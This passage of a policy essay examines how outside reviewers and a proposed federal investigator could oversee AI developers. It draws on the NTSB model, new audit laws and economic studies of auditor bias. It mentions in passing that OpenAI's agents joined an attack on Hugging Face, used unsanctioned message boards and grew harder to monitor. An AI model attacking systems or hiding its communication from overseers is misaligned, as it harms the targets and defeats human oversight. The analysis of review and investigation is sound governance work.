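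The NTSB can investigate without an airline's request. It can demand documents and testimony, and the airline must preserve the wreckage and records. It then publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or order a repair. US law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. An engineer therefore has somewhat less to fear from telling the truth to NTSB investigators than to a prosecutor.

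Congress also had to make the NTSB independent of the rest of the government. Until 1975 the NTSB relied on the Department of Transportation for its administration, and that department also contained the aviation regulator, whose conduct the NTSB sometimes had to examine. An AI investigator could face the same problem if Congress put it inside CAISI, which worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. After an accident with such a product, CAISI might have to investigate its own advice.

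The NTSB depends heavily on the companies it investigates. It doesn't employ experts on every aircraft and engine, so it makes the manufacturer, the airline and sometimes a union *parties* to the investigation. Each party sends technical staff, but no lawyers, to work in groups led by an NTSB investigator. Parties help collect the facts and can submit their own views on the cause. The NTSB's staff write the analysis, and its board decides on the probable cause.

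Featherston and Sterman's *Fly By* reports on doubts about whether this reliance on outside help compromises the agency's independence. It begins with Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, which lost a panel from its fuselage 19 minutes after take-off with 177 people on board. Boeing, which built the aircraft, was a party to the investigation. Unlike the passengers, a company in that position helps to gather the evidence that may be used to blame it, and learns early what the investigators are thinking.

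The NTSB can discipline a party to an investigation. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters non-public details of the Flight 1282 investigation, the agency cut off the company's access to investigative information and continued the investigation. METR could not have disciplined OpenAI in a comparable way, because METR would have lost its own access.

Including several parties also helps because their interests conflict. An airline has good reason to correct a manufacturer that blames the pilots. If the Hugging Face investigation had used the party system, Hugging Face and the researchers who created the ExploitGym benchmark would have taken part alongside OpenAI. Hugging Face knew what had happened on its own servers and had no reason to protect OpenAI. The researchers could have answered any attempt to blame their benchmark.

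### The proposals for an AI investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigator of this kind in the Guardian on 8 September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their article at length. They argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. As far as they knew, the only people who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

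Their investigator could compel documents and testimony, and would have staff able to examine the AI systems involved. It could also bring in outside experts such as METR. METR would not need the developer's invitation to take part in that investigation, but it would still need the developer's goodwill for its other work.

To reassure developers, Arnold and Llerena would limit the investigator. It could open an investigation only after a clear trigger and could examine only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency could take priority over others so that a company didn't face several investigations of the same event.

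The rule about staying within the incident needs careful drafting. A narrow reading would bring back the main defect of the invited investigation, which could not look into the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using since May. An air crash investigator can examine years of maintenance records if they help explain why a part failed. An AI investigator would need the same freedom to trace a cause back into training or examine earlier incidents of the same kind.

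SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* describes a narrower proposal, a bill by Senator Ed Markey to create a board of five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board could subpoena witnesses about hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It might have no authority over the best-known attack of this kind, the one on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a private company and it isn't obvious that its systems fall into either category.

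Some officials can already compel answers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September, sent OpenAI 16 questions and complained that it had redacted important details, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He also objected that the investigators could not query the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). In early October, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks.

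OpenAI can't refuse these inquiries, but they have different purposes from a safety investigation. An attorney general is looking for violations of the law, so a company will answer through its lawyers. California went on to sue OpenAI in November. A senator may care more about holding a good hearing than producing a good technical report. Neither office employs many people who can read a model's chain of thought and work out why it joined an attack.

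### Which powers the laws remove

No US or EU rule in force by December 2026 assigns developers a reviewer for their regular reviews or pays that reviewer from a common fund. Several rules do remove or weaken other powers that developers have over their reviewers.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Choosing | Paying | Limiting access | Refusing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July, with audits from 2028 | Developer chooses, within rules on competence and independence | Developer pays, but not according to results | Auditor gets what it reasonably needs | Large developers can't refuse |
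| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September, with criteria due by 2028 | Developer chooses | Developer may pay market rates, but not according to results | Left to the parties | Developer can refuse |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Signatory chooses | Signatory can pay | Signatory must give adequate access | Signatory can't refuse, with exceptions |
| FRONTIER AI Act | A bill that Congress has not passed | Only licensed reviewers qualify | No levy in Kalkar and colleagues' summary | No rule in the same summary | The largest developers couldn't refuse |

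Illinois goes further than any other state. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the annual audits start in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must be technically competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee.

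According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The act requires each developer to write, publish and carry out its own safety framework, which must cover models it uses internally as well as those it sells. The Illinois audits should therefore fill a gap that critics found in OpenAI's November agreements, because an auditor will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. But a company that expects an audit has a reason to write vague commitments, and an auditor who only checks compliance can't do much about those.

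Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act has detailed rules on screening auditors for conflicts and publishing their reports. Legislators also protected proprietary information and exempted some material from the state's freedom of information law, so the public may not be able to read everything the auditor finds. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford.

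California's SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as the deadline for organisations to obtain the designation, but it is the deadline for the agency's preparations. The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation. A developer that does hire one can cite the audit in court, where it is relevant but not conclusive.

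The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts and is free from the assessed company's control. A designated organisation can't have any operational or management dependence on a company it assesses. METR relies on developers' models, so it might have difficulty meeting that requirement, depending on how the agency interprets "operational".

SB 813 has a good rule on redactions. The reviewer makes them, can do so only for listed reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. But the rule covers only the annual reports in which a reviewer describes its own methods, governance and funding, and not what it writes about a developer, where redactions matter most.

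A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A register would help outsiders see who audits AI, but a developer could still choose a lenient auditor just as easily.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires developers who sign it to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer appoints the evaluator and passes the evaluator's report to the EU's AI Office as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluator keeps control over publishing its findings, but the public may get only a summary without commercial secrets.

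The AI Act itself is stronger than the code. It lets the European Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access, which on paper removes all four of the developer's powers. But the Commission doesn't have to use this authority after an accident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack, but EU incident rules didn't require an independent external investigation. In California, officials said the attack didn't even meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

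Representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July 2026. As Kalkar and colleagues summarise the bill, organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess the largest developers every six months to verify that they were reducing catastrophic risks. Singh (2026) reports in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI supports the requirement for independent verification. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

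Legislators have thus restricted developers' power to refuse a review but mostly left them the power to choose and pay the reviewer. This could make AI audits even more like credit ratings. If the law requires every large developer to buy a report each year and lets it choose the auditor, auditors will compete for the business, and a reputation for severity won't help them win it. Illinois's rules on fees and conflicts of interest offer some protection, but they can't remove an auditor's hope of being hired again the next year. Compulsory reviews are still better than none, because they prevent a company from cancelling an audit when it expects bad news. But a legislature that makes reviews compulsory has more reason to take over the choice of reviewer, because it has created the market for them.

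### Objections to taking the choice away

A fair objection from defenders of the present system is that there may not be enough independent reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors. Government has the same difficulty. Whitford (2026), in *Hugging Face hack shows need for strong US AI testing body*, quotes a White House official who said the government's testing team could "certainly benefit" from more resources but that hiring was difficult.

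Assigning reviewers to developers takes no more experts than letting developers choose them, though it doesn't increase the supply. The same METR employee could examine the same monitoring system for a fund administrator instead of for OpenAI. A fund could also pay for training, which Kalkar and colleagues include in their budget. An investigator could borrow engineers from developers, as the NTSB does from Boeing. The shortage of experts is a good reason to begin with the few largest developers and to be wary of filling the gap with big accounting and consulting firms, many of which have other business with those developers, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

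Political capture is a more serious worry. A president who wants the AI industry to grow quickly could appoint mild investigators, and one with a grudge against a company could send in hostile ones. The NTSB isn't immune, since President Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term had ended. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could sit outside government, like the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, but the industry might then capture it. California has already invited some industry influence, because the working groups on SB 813's criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge will be useful, but they will be helping to write the rules for the reviewers of their own companies.

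Drawing reviewers by lot offers some protection, because a politician who controls the list still can't steer a particular reviewer to a particular company. Keeping more than one kind of review also helps, since a captured investigator would do much more damage if the law made it the only one allowed in. METR gets its money from donors and its access from developers, while a federal investigator would get both from the government. They would face different enough pressures that one might report something the other would leave out.

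The law also moves more slowly than model releases, so a statute that listed particular tests would soon be out of date. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. At that rate, a developer will release about nine models between the signing of the Illinois act and the first audit under it, and about three between assessments under the FRONTIER AI Act.

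A statute can set who picks the reviewer and who pays, and leave the test methods to a body that can revise them quickly. The rules on selection and payment need not change with each new model. Investigations can still be slow. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish one, whereas the Hugging Face investigators published four weeks after they started. To reduce the delay, the NTSB releases a short preliminary report of the facts, usually within about a month, and an AI investigator could do the same.

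Developers may object most to one organisation holding all their secrets. Kalkar and colleagues would give the supervising body the full record of every review, including the confidential parts. A spy who got into its files could learn the weaknesses of every leading AI company at once, which would be worse than any theft from a single reviewer. The proposed safeguards include security checks on staff and controlled environments that restrict copying. The fund administrator wouldn't see any findings, because it doesn't need them to pay the bills.

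It would be safer still not to collect the evidence in one place. The supervising body could hold the conclusions and leave the raw transcripts and model files with the developer, which would have a legal duty to preserve them and where inspectors could read them. The body could also keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that no longer matches if anyone changes them. This would reveal later tampering, but someone would still have to check that the developer had provided the right files for fingerprinting.

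## Does dependence on the developer change what reviewers report?

Whether legislators should take over choosing reviewers depends partly on how much harm the present arrangement does. Outsiders have reviewed AI developers for only a few years, so most of the good evidence comes from accounting, pollution control, credit rating and medicine. Reviewers in those fields usually depend on a company for fees, whereas METR depends on AI developers mainly for access. Studies of fees may therefore apply much better to Accenture than to METR.

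### How one client gains leverage

The best-known theory comes from the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo. In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), she defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a problem in the client's accounts and report it.

A review can fail to disclose a dangerous flaw because the reviewer doesn't find it or because the reviewer finds it but doesn't report it. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding a flaw in a model and a 50% chance of reporting it once found. The public will hear about the flaw 40% of the time, the same as with a reviewer who reports everything but has only a 40% chance of finding the flaw. Fear of losing a client mainly affects reporting, while poor access mainly affects discovery.

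Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, explain DeAngelo's view of how clients gain leverage over auditors. The first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor has a lot to learn. Auditors compete for the client by bidding below cost for the first year, and they expect to make up the loss with profits on later audits. If the client leaves early, the auditor loses those later profits, so a threat to leave gives the client bargaining power.

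A reviewer can depend on the developer without charging a fee. For example, much of what METR learned about Anthropic's monitoring system in March would be wasted if Anthropic never invited METR back.

DeAngelo thought the risk of losing other clients would discourage an auditor from going easy on any one client. If the others found out, they might leave, because the auditor's name on their accounts would no longer reassure anyone. A big firm has more future business to lose if it is caught.

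An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for AI. One reviewer has five possible hosts and another has a hundred, and each host offers the same amount of future work. A single host accounts for 20% of the first reviewer's future work and 1% of the second's. Both reviewers have found something embarrassing about a host. A frank report would carry a 50% chance of losing that host, so each would lose half a host's work on average. A softened report would keep the host, but if anyone exposed the softening, all the reviewer's other hosts would leave.

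The reviewer with five hosts would then lose the other four. That reviewer benefits from softening if the chance of exposure is below 12.5%, because a 12.5% chance of losing four hosts is an expected loss of half a host. The reviewer with a hundred hosts would lose 99, so softening is beneficial only if the chance is below about 0.5%. Having few hosts therefore makes softening more tempting, because each host matters more and the reviewer has fewer other hosts to lose if caught.

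AI reviewers have much closer to five hosts than a hundred. Their position may be worse than the example suggests, because the example assumes that the other hosts dislike leniency. A company that wants investors to believe its accounts has some reason to avoid an auditor known for leniency. An AI developer has less to gain from a strict reviewer, and a harsh report on OpenAI could make Google more nervous about inviting the reviewer who wrote it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?" Donors and fellow researchers may give METR some of the incentive to be strict that DeAngelo's auditors get from their other clients, since they would probably mind a lenient report more than any developer would.

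Simunic and Stein had doubts about the theory because nobody had shown that auditors learn enough in the first year to create this kind of leverage. They also found DeAngelo's link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a problem very vague.

*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found the opposite of what the leverage argument predicts. It studied the local offices of the five biggest accounting firms. A single client rarely matters much to such a large firm, but it can matter a great deal to the office that audits it. The data covered 6,747 American companies and 499 offices. Of these companies, 2,439 were losing money or had negative cash flow from operations, and the auditors formally warned that 224 of them might not survive another year. The larger a client was relative to the office's other clients, the more likely the office was to issue the warning. The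 larger clients also seemed to have less freedom to manipulate their reported earnings.

Reynolds and Francis attribute this strictness to auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputations. They calculate that if General Motors lost 10% of its market value and investors sued its auditor for the loss, the claim would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite a later study that also found stricter reporting on relatively large clients.

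Jere Francis sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as evidence in a debate about restricting auditors' consulting work. His university chair was named after KPMG, one of the five firms, which is a reason to check the analysis carefully but doesn't make the result wrong. Auditors can also be strict with big clients on average and still fail disastrously with one of them. Arthur Andersen, another of the five, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its audits of Enron, a very large client of its Houston office.

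The result is good evidence that dependence doesn't always make reviewers lenient. But the penalties that seem to have kept those auditors honest are much weaker for AI reviewers. If a company goes bankrupt and its auditor gave no warning, everyone can see that, and investors who lost money can sue. If METR played down a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, the public might never find out, and even if it did, it isn't clear who could sue METR.

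### When the company picks and pays

The strongest evidence that the terms on which a reviewer works can change what it reports comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year to measure emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for 233 plants chosen at random from 473. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

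The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, whatever the auditor found. Plants outside the reform reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the technicians' earned more.

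Under the old system, the auditors' reports were often false. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but when technicians repeated the measurements, 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit.

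In the reformed group, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants also polluted less, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to find out. The reform didn't eliminate dishonesty, since a suspicious number of readings still fell just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the reformed plants than at the others, so more honest firms joining the reform can't fully explain the improvement. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, which weakens any defense of an AI reviewer that relies on the integrity of its staff.

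Duflo and colleagues made the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think each change depended on the others. If a central pool pays but the plant still picks the auditor, lenient auditors get the work. If the auditor is assigned but the fee is too low to cover the measurements, the auditor may skip them. Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy, because reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when that pay began. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a comparison over time rather than between randomly assigned groups.

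The experiment provides evidence about how reviewers are selected and paid, and about having a second team check their work. It supports proposals to assign reviewers and pay them from a common fund. But it provides almost no evidence about scope or access, because the auditors had a fixed list of pollutants and could take samples at the plant's chimney or waste pipe. An AI developer can decide what its reviewers measure and whether they get the access they need to measure it.

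Gujarat's old audit system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. False reporting was still widespread. However, the regulator barely used the audits and rarely checked them, so the failure may be due more to weak enforcement than to flaws in certification or rotation.

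There is no good reason to expect similar numbers in AI reviews. Plants in Gujarat could buy a report for less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them, while nothing suggests that METR or Apollo invents data. But technicians in Gujarat could expose false readings by repeating the measurement a week or two later, and AI reviews are rarely rechecked in a comparable way. For example, no second team checked how well the Hugging Face investigators had read their transcripts.

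A change at the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) gives a cleaner test of whether the source of payment affects ratings. Until July 1974, investors paid for S&P's bond ratings. S&P then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

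The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. This lowered interest rates on the bonds by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Jiang and colleagues reported in the published version of the paper in 2012 that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring in larger fees or those of lower credit quality. If S&P had become more optimistic about corporate bonds, or had started getting better information from every issuer, its other ratings should have risen too.

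The comparison's main weakness is that its benchmark, Moody's, was already charging issuers, so it shows that S&P moved towards Moody's but not which agency had been right. It also covers only one change at one company, half a century ago. Still, Duflo and colleagues cite more recent work that points the same way. That work compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, only one of which charged issuers, and found a wider gap where the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

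The paid reviewers in these cases also hope for repeat business, because an issuer that pays for a rating can take its next bond to another agency. The evidence therefore applies most directly to Accenture, which Anthropic pays, and to Apollo when it charges a developer the market rate. METR takes no fee but still hopes to be invited back.

Replacing the company's money with someone else's can also create a new bias. Fazeli (2020), in the unpublished draft *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Generous ratings suit investors who want these bonds but face rules that make low-rated ones costly to hold. METR refuses developers' money, but it could feel some pressure from its donors to produce alarming results, since many people who fund work on AI risk think the risk is serious.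 No evidence here shows that METR has slanted its results this way.

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship on a much larger scale. A systematic review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, published by the Cochrane Collaboration, compares drug and device studies that manufacturers sponsored with studies that they didn't. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a version that covered 48 papers and found that sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms. A later version, from 2017, drew on 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Its results were similar to those of earlier reviews.

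Sponsors were not randomly assigned to these trials. Companies may pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. They can also choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or a dose that favors their own product. Every number in the resulting paper might then be correct, and the researchers might have written what they believed. The Cochrane evidence therefore covers payment and scope together, and the part about scope is more useful for AI. OpenAI, for example, kept its safeguards out of the Hugging Face report without needing anyone to falsify a finding.

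Partial funding from elsewhere seems to go with somewhat less favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in about 80% of 106 trials with mixed funding. There was a similar gap between trials with and without company employees among their authors. The mixed-funded trials may have asked different questions, and doctors probably cite successful treatments more than failed ones, which would raise both figures. Still, the 80% figure is a reason not to assume that outside money solves the problem. The Hugging Face investigation also had mixed support, since donors paid METR's costs while OpenAI provided the computing.

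### When the reviewer takes no fee

A study of the 2020 US election is closer to METR's situation. Academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker worked with Meta to find out how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Meta supplied the data and its own researchers, but it didn't pay the academics. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In a 2023 article in Science, he called the arrangement "independence by permission".

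Wagner thought the research was rigorous, but he objected that Meta's influence over the agenda and the work limited how independent the academics could be. He didn't accuse them of hiding anything. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew far more about what the company held, and the academics couldn't ask for datasets they didn't know existed.

The academics replied that the project had strong protections. They had the final say over their papers and registered their planned analyses in advance, so they couldn't quietly drop a result that Meta disliked. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems but couldn't block a finding for being unfavourable. They also pointed out that no outsider could have altered the feeds of consenting Facebook users during an election without Meta's help.

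Both sides can be right, because the protections covered what reviewers could report, while Wagner's objection was mostly about what they could find out. His article is one observer's judgement and doesn't identify a conclusion that would have changed under other terms. It shows why a reviewer who refuses a fee and keeps editorial control may still depend on the company. The case is about access and scope, and it closely resembles METR's position at OpenAI, where investigators could request transcripts but couldn't search the company's systems.

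A company can also learn how to get more favorable reviews. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency got better ratings than similar firms, but were no less likely to default. The benefit was larger for firms that had more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

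Pressure would fit DeAngelo's theory, but a company can manipulate its rating without the agency compromising at all. A company that has been through several ratings knows which figures matter and can present them well. Similarly, Anthropic has learned from METR's past reviews which arguments METR finds convincing. It could use this knowledge to collect better evidence, which would be welcome, or to write a more persuasive report about the same risks. Even an honest reviewer would struggle to tell which it had done. Changing the reviewer would help more with this problem than changing who pays.

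Mählmann's comparison isn't an experiment, so firms that stay with an agency for years may differ from others in ways he couldn't observe. But his finding about defaults suggests that the better ratings were undeserved, which the S&P study didn't show.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In AI, there is some evidence about how developers treat employees who deal with reviewers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and that two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

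OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. It described the misconduct as going beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied that it was about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

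In a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and hadn't specified what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

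Balesni called the stated reason a pretext and said that OpenAI had dismissed him and Korbak for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, which implies that such sharing was part of its case. The two sides agree on that but dispute whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three researchers shared. OpenAI would have been entitled to act if an employee had given METR secrets that the agreement didn't cover. It may also have legal reasons for saying little, as thezvi acknowledges, although he largely sides with the researchers.

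The dismissals could affect future reviews whoever is right. CNBC reported that Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The dismissals can't have changed METR's report on Hugging Face, which had come out in August. But an engineer who has seen the company's main contact for METR lose his job may volunteer less to the next review team. That team could report everything it found and still miss what the engineer would have mentioned.

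In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep working with outside assessors and to set out clearly how employees may deal with them. thezvi quotes a memo in which a research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. The rules for Apollo's pilot are strict, but they do spell out how staff may talk to assessors.

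### Testing the effect on AI reports

The dismissals concern what reviewers can find out. The most direct evidence about what they write is the Hugging Face investigators' admission that hoping for future invitations influenced some of their judgement calls. METR has published findings that its hosts can't have welcomed, but those don't show how often it softened its wording.

Measuring whether dependence on the developer changes what reviewers report would require comparing reviews of the same system under different terms. METR and Redwood's two projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 differed in both terms and subject, so any difference between the reports could come from the subject. An experiment like the one in Gujarat would also need far more reviews than AI developers now host. METR lists 22 assessments, while Duflo and colleagues had over 13,000 pollution readings.

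A smaller test might be possible, based on a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that Duflo and colleagues mention. In it, an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A government institute could hide a known flaw in a model, then have one team review it under a developer's usual terms and another under terms that give the developer no say over future work. If both teams kept private logs, the institute could see whether a team that failed to report the flaw had missed it or had found it and played it down. The developer would have to cooperate, and reviewers who suspected a test might report more frankly than usual. One trial would prove little, but a dozen could begin to show whether the hope of being invited back influences AI reviewers as much as fees influenced S&P.

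## Is a reviewer's own disclosure of the conflict enough?

Until someone runs such trials, readers have to judge a review partly by what its authors disclose about their own conflicts. Footnote 5 of the Hugging Face report is unusually frank. Wijk and colleagues wrote there that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they wanted to avoid discouraging companies from sharing information about misbehaving AI. During the investigation they were "consciously aware" that they might give developers a reason not to bring in outsiders after the next serious incident. These considerations affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

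### What footnote 5 leaves out

METR had already disclosed that its subsidised use of AI products gives it an incentive to stay cordial with companies, but it hadn't said whether the incentive had changed anything. In footnote 5, the investigators acknowledged that the pressure had some effect and named the stages of the work where they felt it.

The investigators described two motives. METR's wish to keep its access is self-interested, while the wish to see future incidents investigated serves the public. But both are reasons to write a milder report, so an investigator who softens a sentence to protect METR's access can sincerely believe she is doing it for the public.

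The footnote doesn't identify the judgement calls. The investigators may have replaced a harsh verb with a neutral one, chosen not to contest a redaction, or left out a finding. They also didn't say whether the calls favoured OpenAI. Most readers will assume so, but an investigator who notices the temptation to be gentle may overcorrect and keep a criticism she would otherwise have cut. Readers can't tell how large the effect was either, because the wording would fit both a changed verb and a missing finding.

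The assurance at the end of the footnote applies only to claims that the investigators made, so it could be true even if they left out the most important one.

The investigators also couldn't disclose influences they hadn't noticed. In his doctoral thesis on disclosure, Cain argues that conflicts of interest bias advice more often through unconscious motives than through deliberate corruption. If he is right, even an honest reviewer will underestimate the effect, so readers should treat the disclosure in footnote 5 as a minimum.

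### What a redaction statement covers

The redaction statement at the top of the same report addresses a different risk, that OpenAI might have deleted information readers needed. Wijk and colleagues say it indicates whether they believe OpenAI removed important information without the two sides agreeing on how to describe it. They would therefore have had to qualify the statement only if OpenAI had removed something they considered important to their conclusions and the text did not mention the gap.

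An out-of-scope subject such as OpenAI's safeguards can't meet those conditions, so the statement would have read the same whether the safeguards were excellent or useless.

The statement also doesn't cover claims that the authors decided not to make. Suppose an investigator's draft concludes that a company could have stopped an attack a day earlier, and cites a record of ignored alerts. If the conclusion stays in the report and the company deletes the record, the deletion is important. But if the investigator drops the conclusion first, the record no longer supports anything in the report, so the company can delete it and the investigator can still truthfully state that nothing important to the conclusions is missing.

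A reviewer who knows a company well can also predict what it will object to and leave that out of the draft, so the company has less to remove. A statement that the company removed nothing may therefore mean that the company was tolerant or that the reviewer was cautious.

The Hugging Face report omits some of the keywords that OpenAI had used to select transcripts, because they named outside services that nobody had publicly connected with the incident. The investigators made this harmless omission themselves, so a statement about OpenAI's redactions didn't have to mention it, but they disclosed it in a footnote anyway.

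Brundage and colleagues complain that public information about AI assessments rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. A redaction statement can show whether the developer withheld something, but not whether the reviewer softened it.

### How much a clean report should reassure

A simple calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose the developer has a serious problem in 300 of 1,000 reviews. Suppose also that reviewers never raise a false alarm, so the other 700 reviews all end in a clean report, meaning one that describes no serious problem.

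Suppose 300 of 1,000 reviewed systems have a serious problem. If reviewers report 80% of these problems, they report 240 and leave out 60. That leaves 760 clean reports, and 60 of them, or about 8%, omit a serious problem. If reviewers report only 50%, there are 850 clean reports, and 150 of them, or about 18%, omit one. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a reporting rate *r*, the chance of a problem after a clean report is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

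| Reviewers' practice | Share of all problems reported | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Wide scope, frank reviewers | 80% | 8% |
| Wide scope, timid reviewers | 50% | 18% |
| Frank reviewers, but half of all problems out of scope | 40% | 20% |
| The whole subject out of scope | 0% | 30% |

A reader of footnote 5 knows that the conflict may have lowered the reporting rate, but not by how much. A fall from 80% to 79% would hardly change the remaining risk, while a fall to 50% would more than double it. A reader who thinks 80% and 50% are equally likely should put the risk at about 13%, which is too high if the reviewers were frank and too low if they were timid. A regulator that steps in whenever the risk exceeds 10% can't determine from the footnote whether to act.

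The numbers are invented, but they show that a narrow scope can do as much harm as timidity. In the table, frank reviewers who could examine only half the problems leave slightly more risk than timid reviewers who could examine everything.

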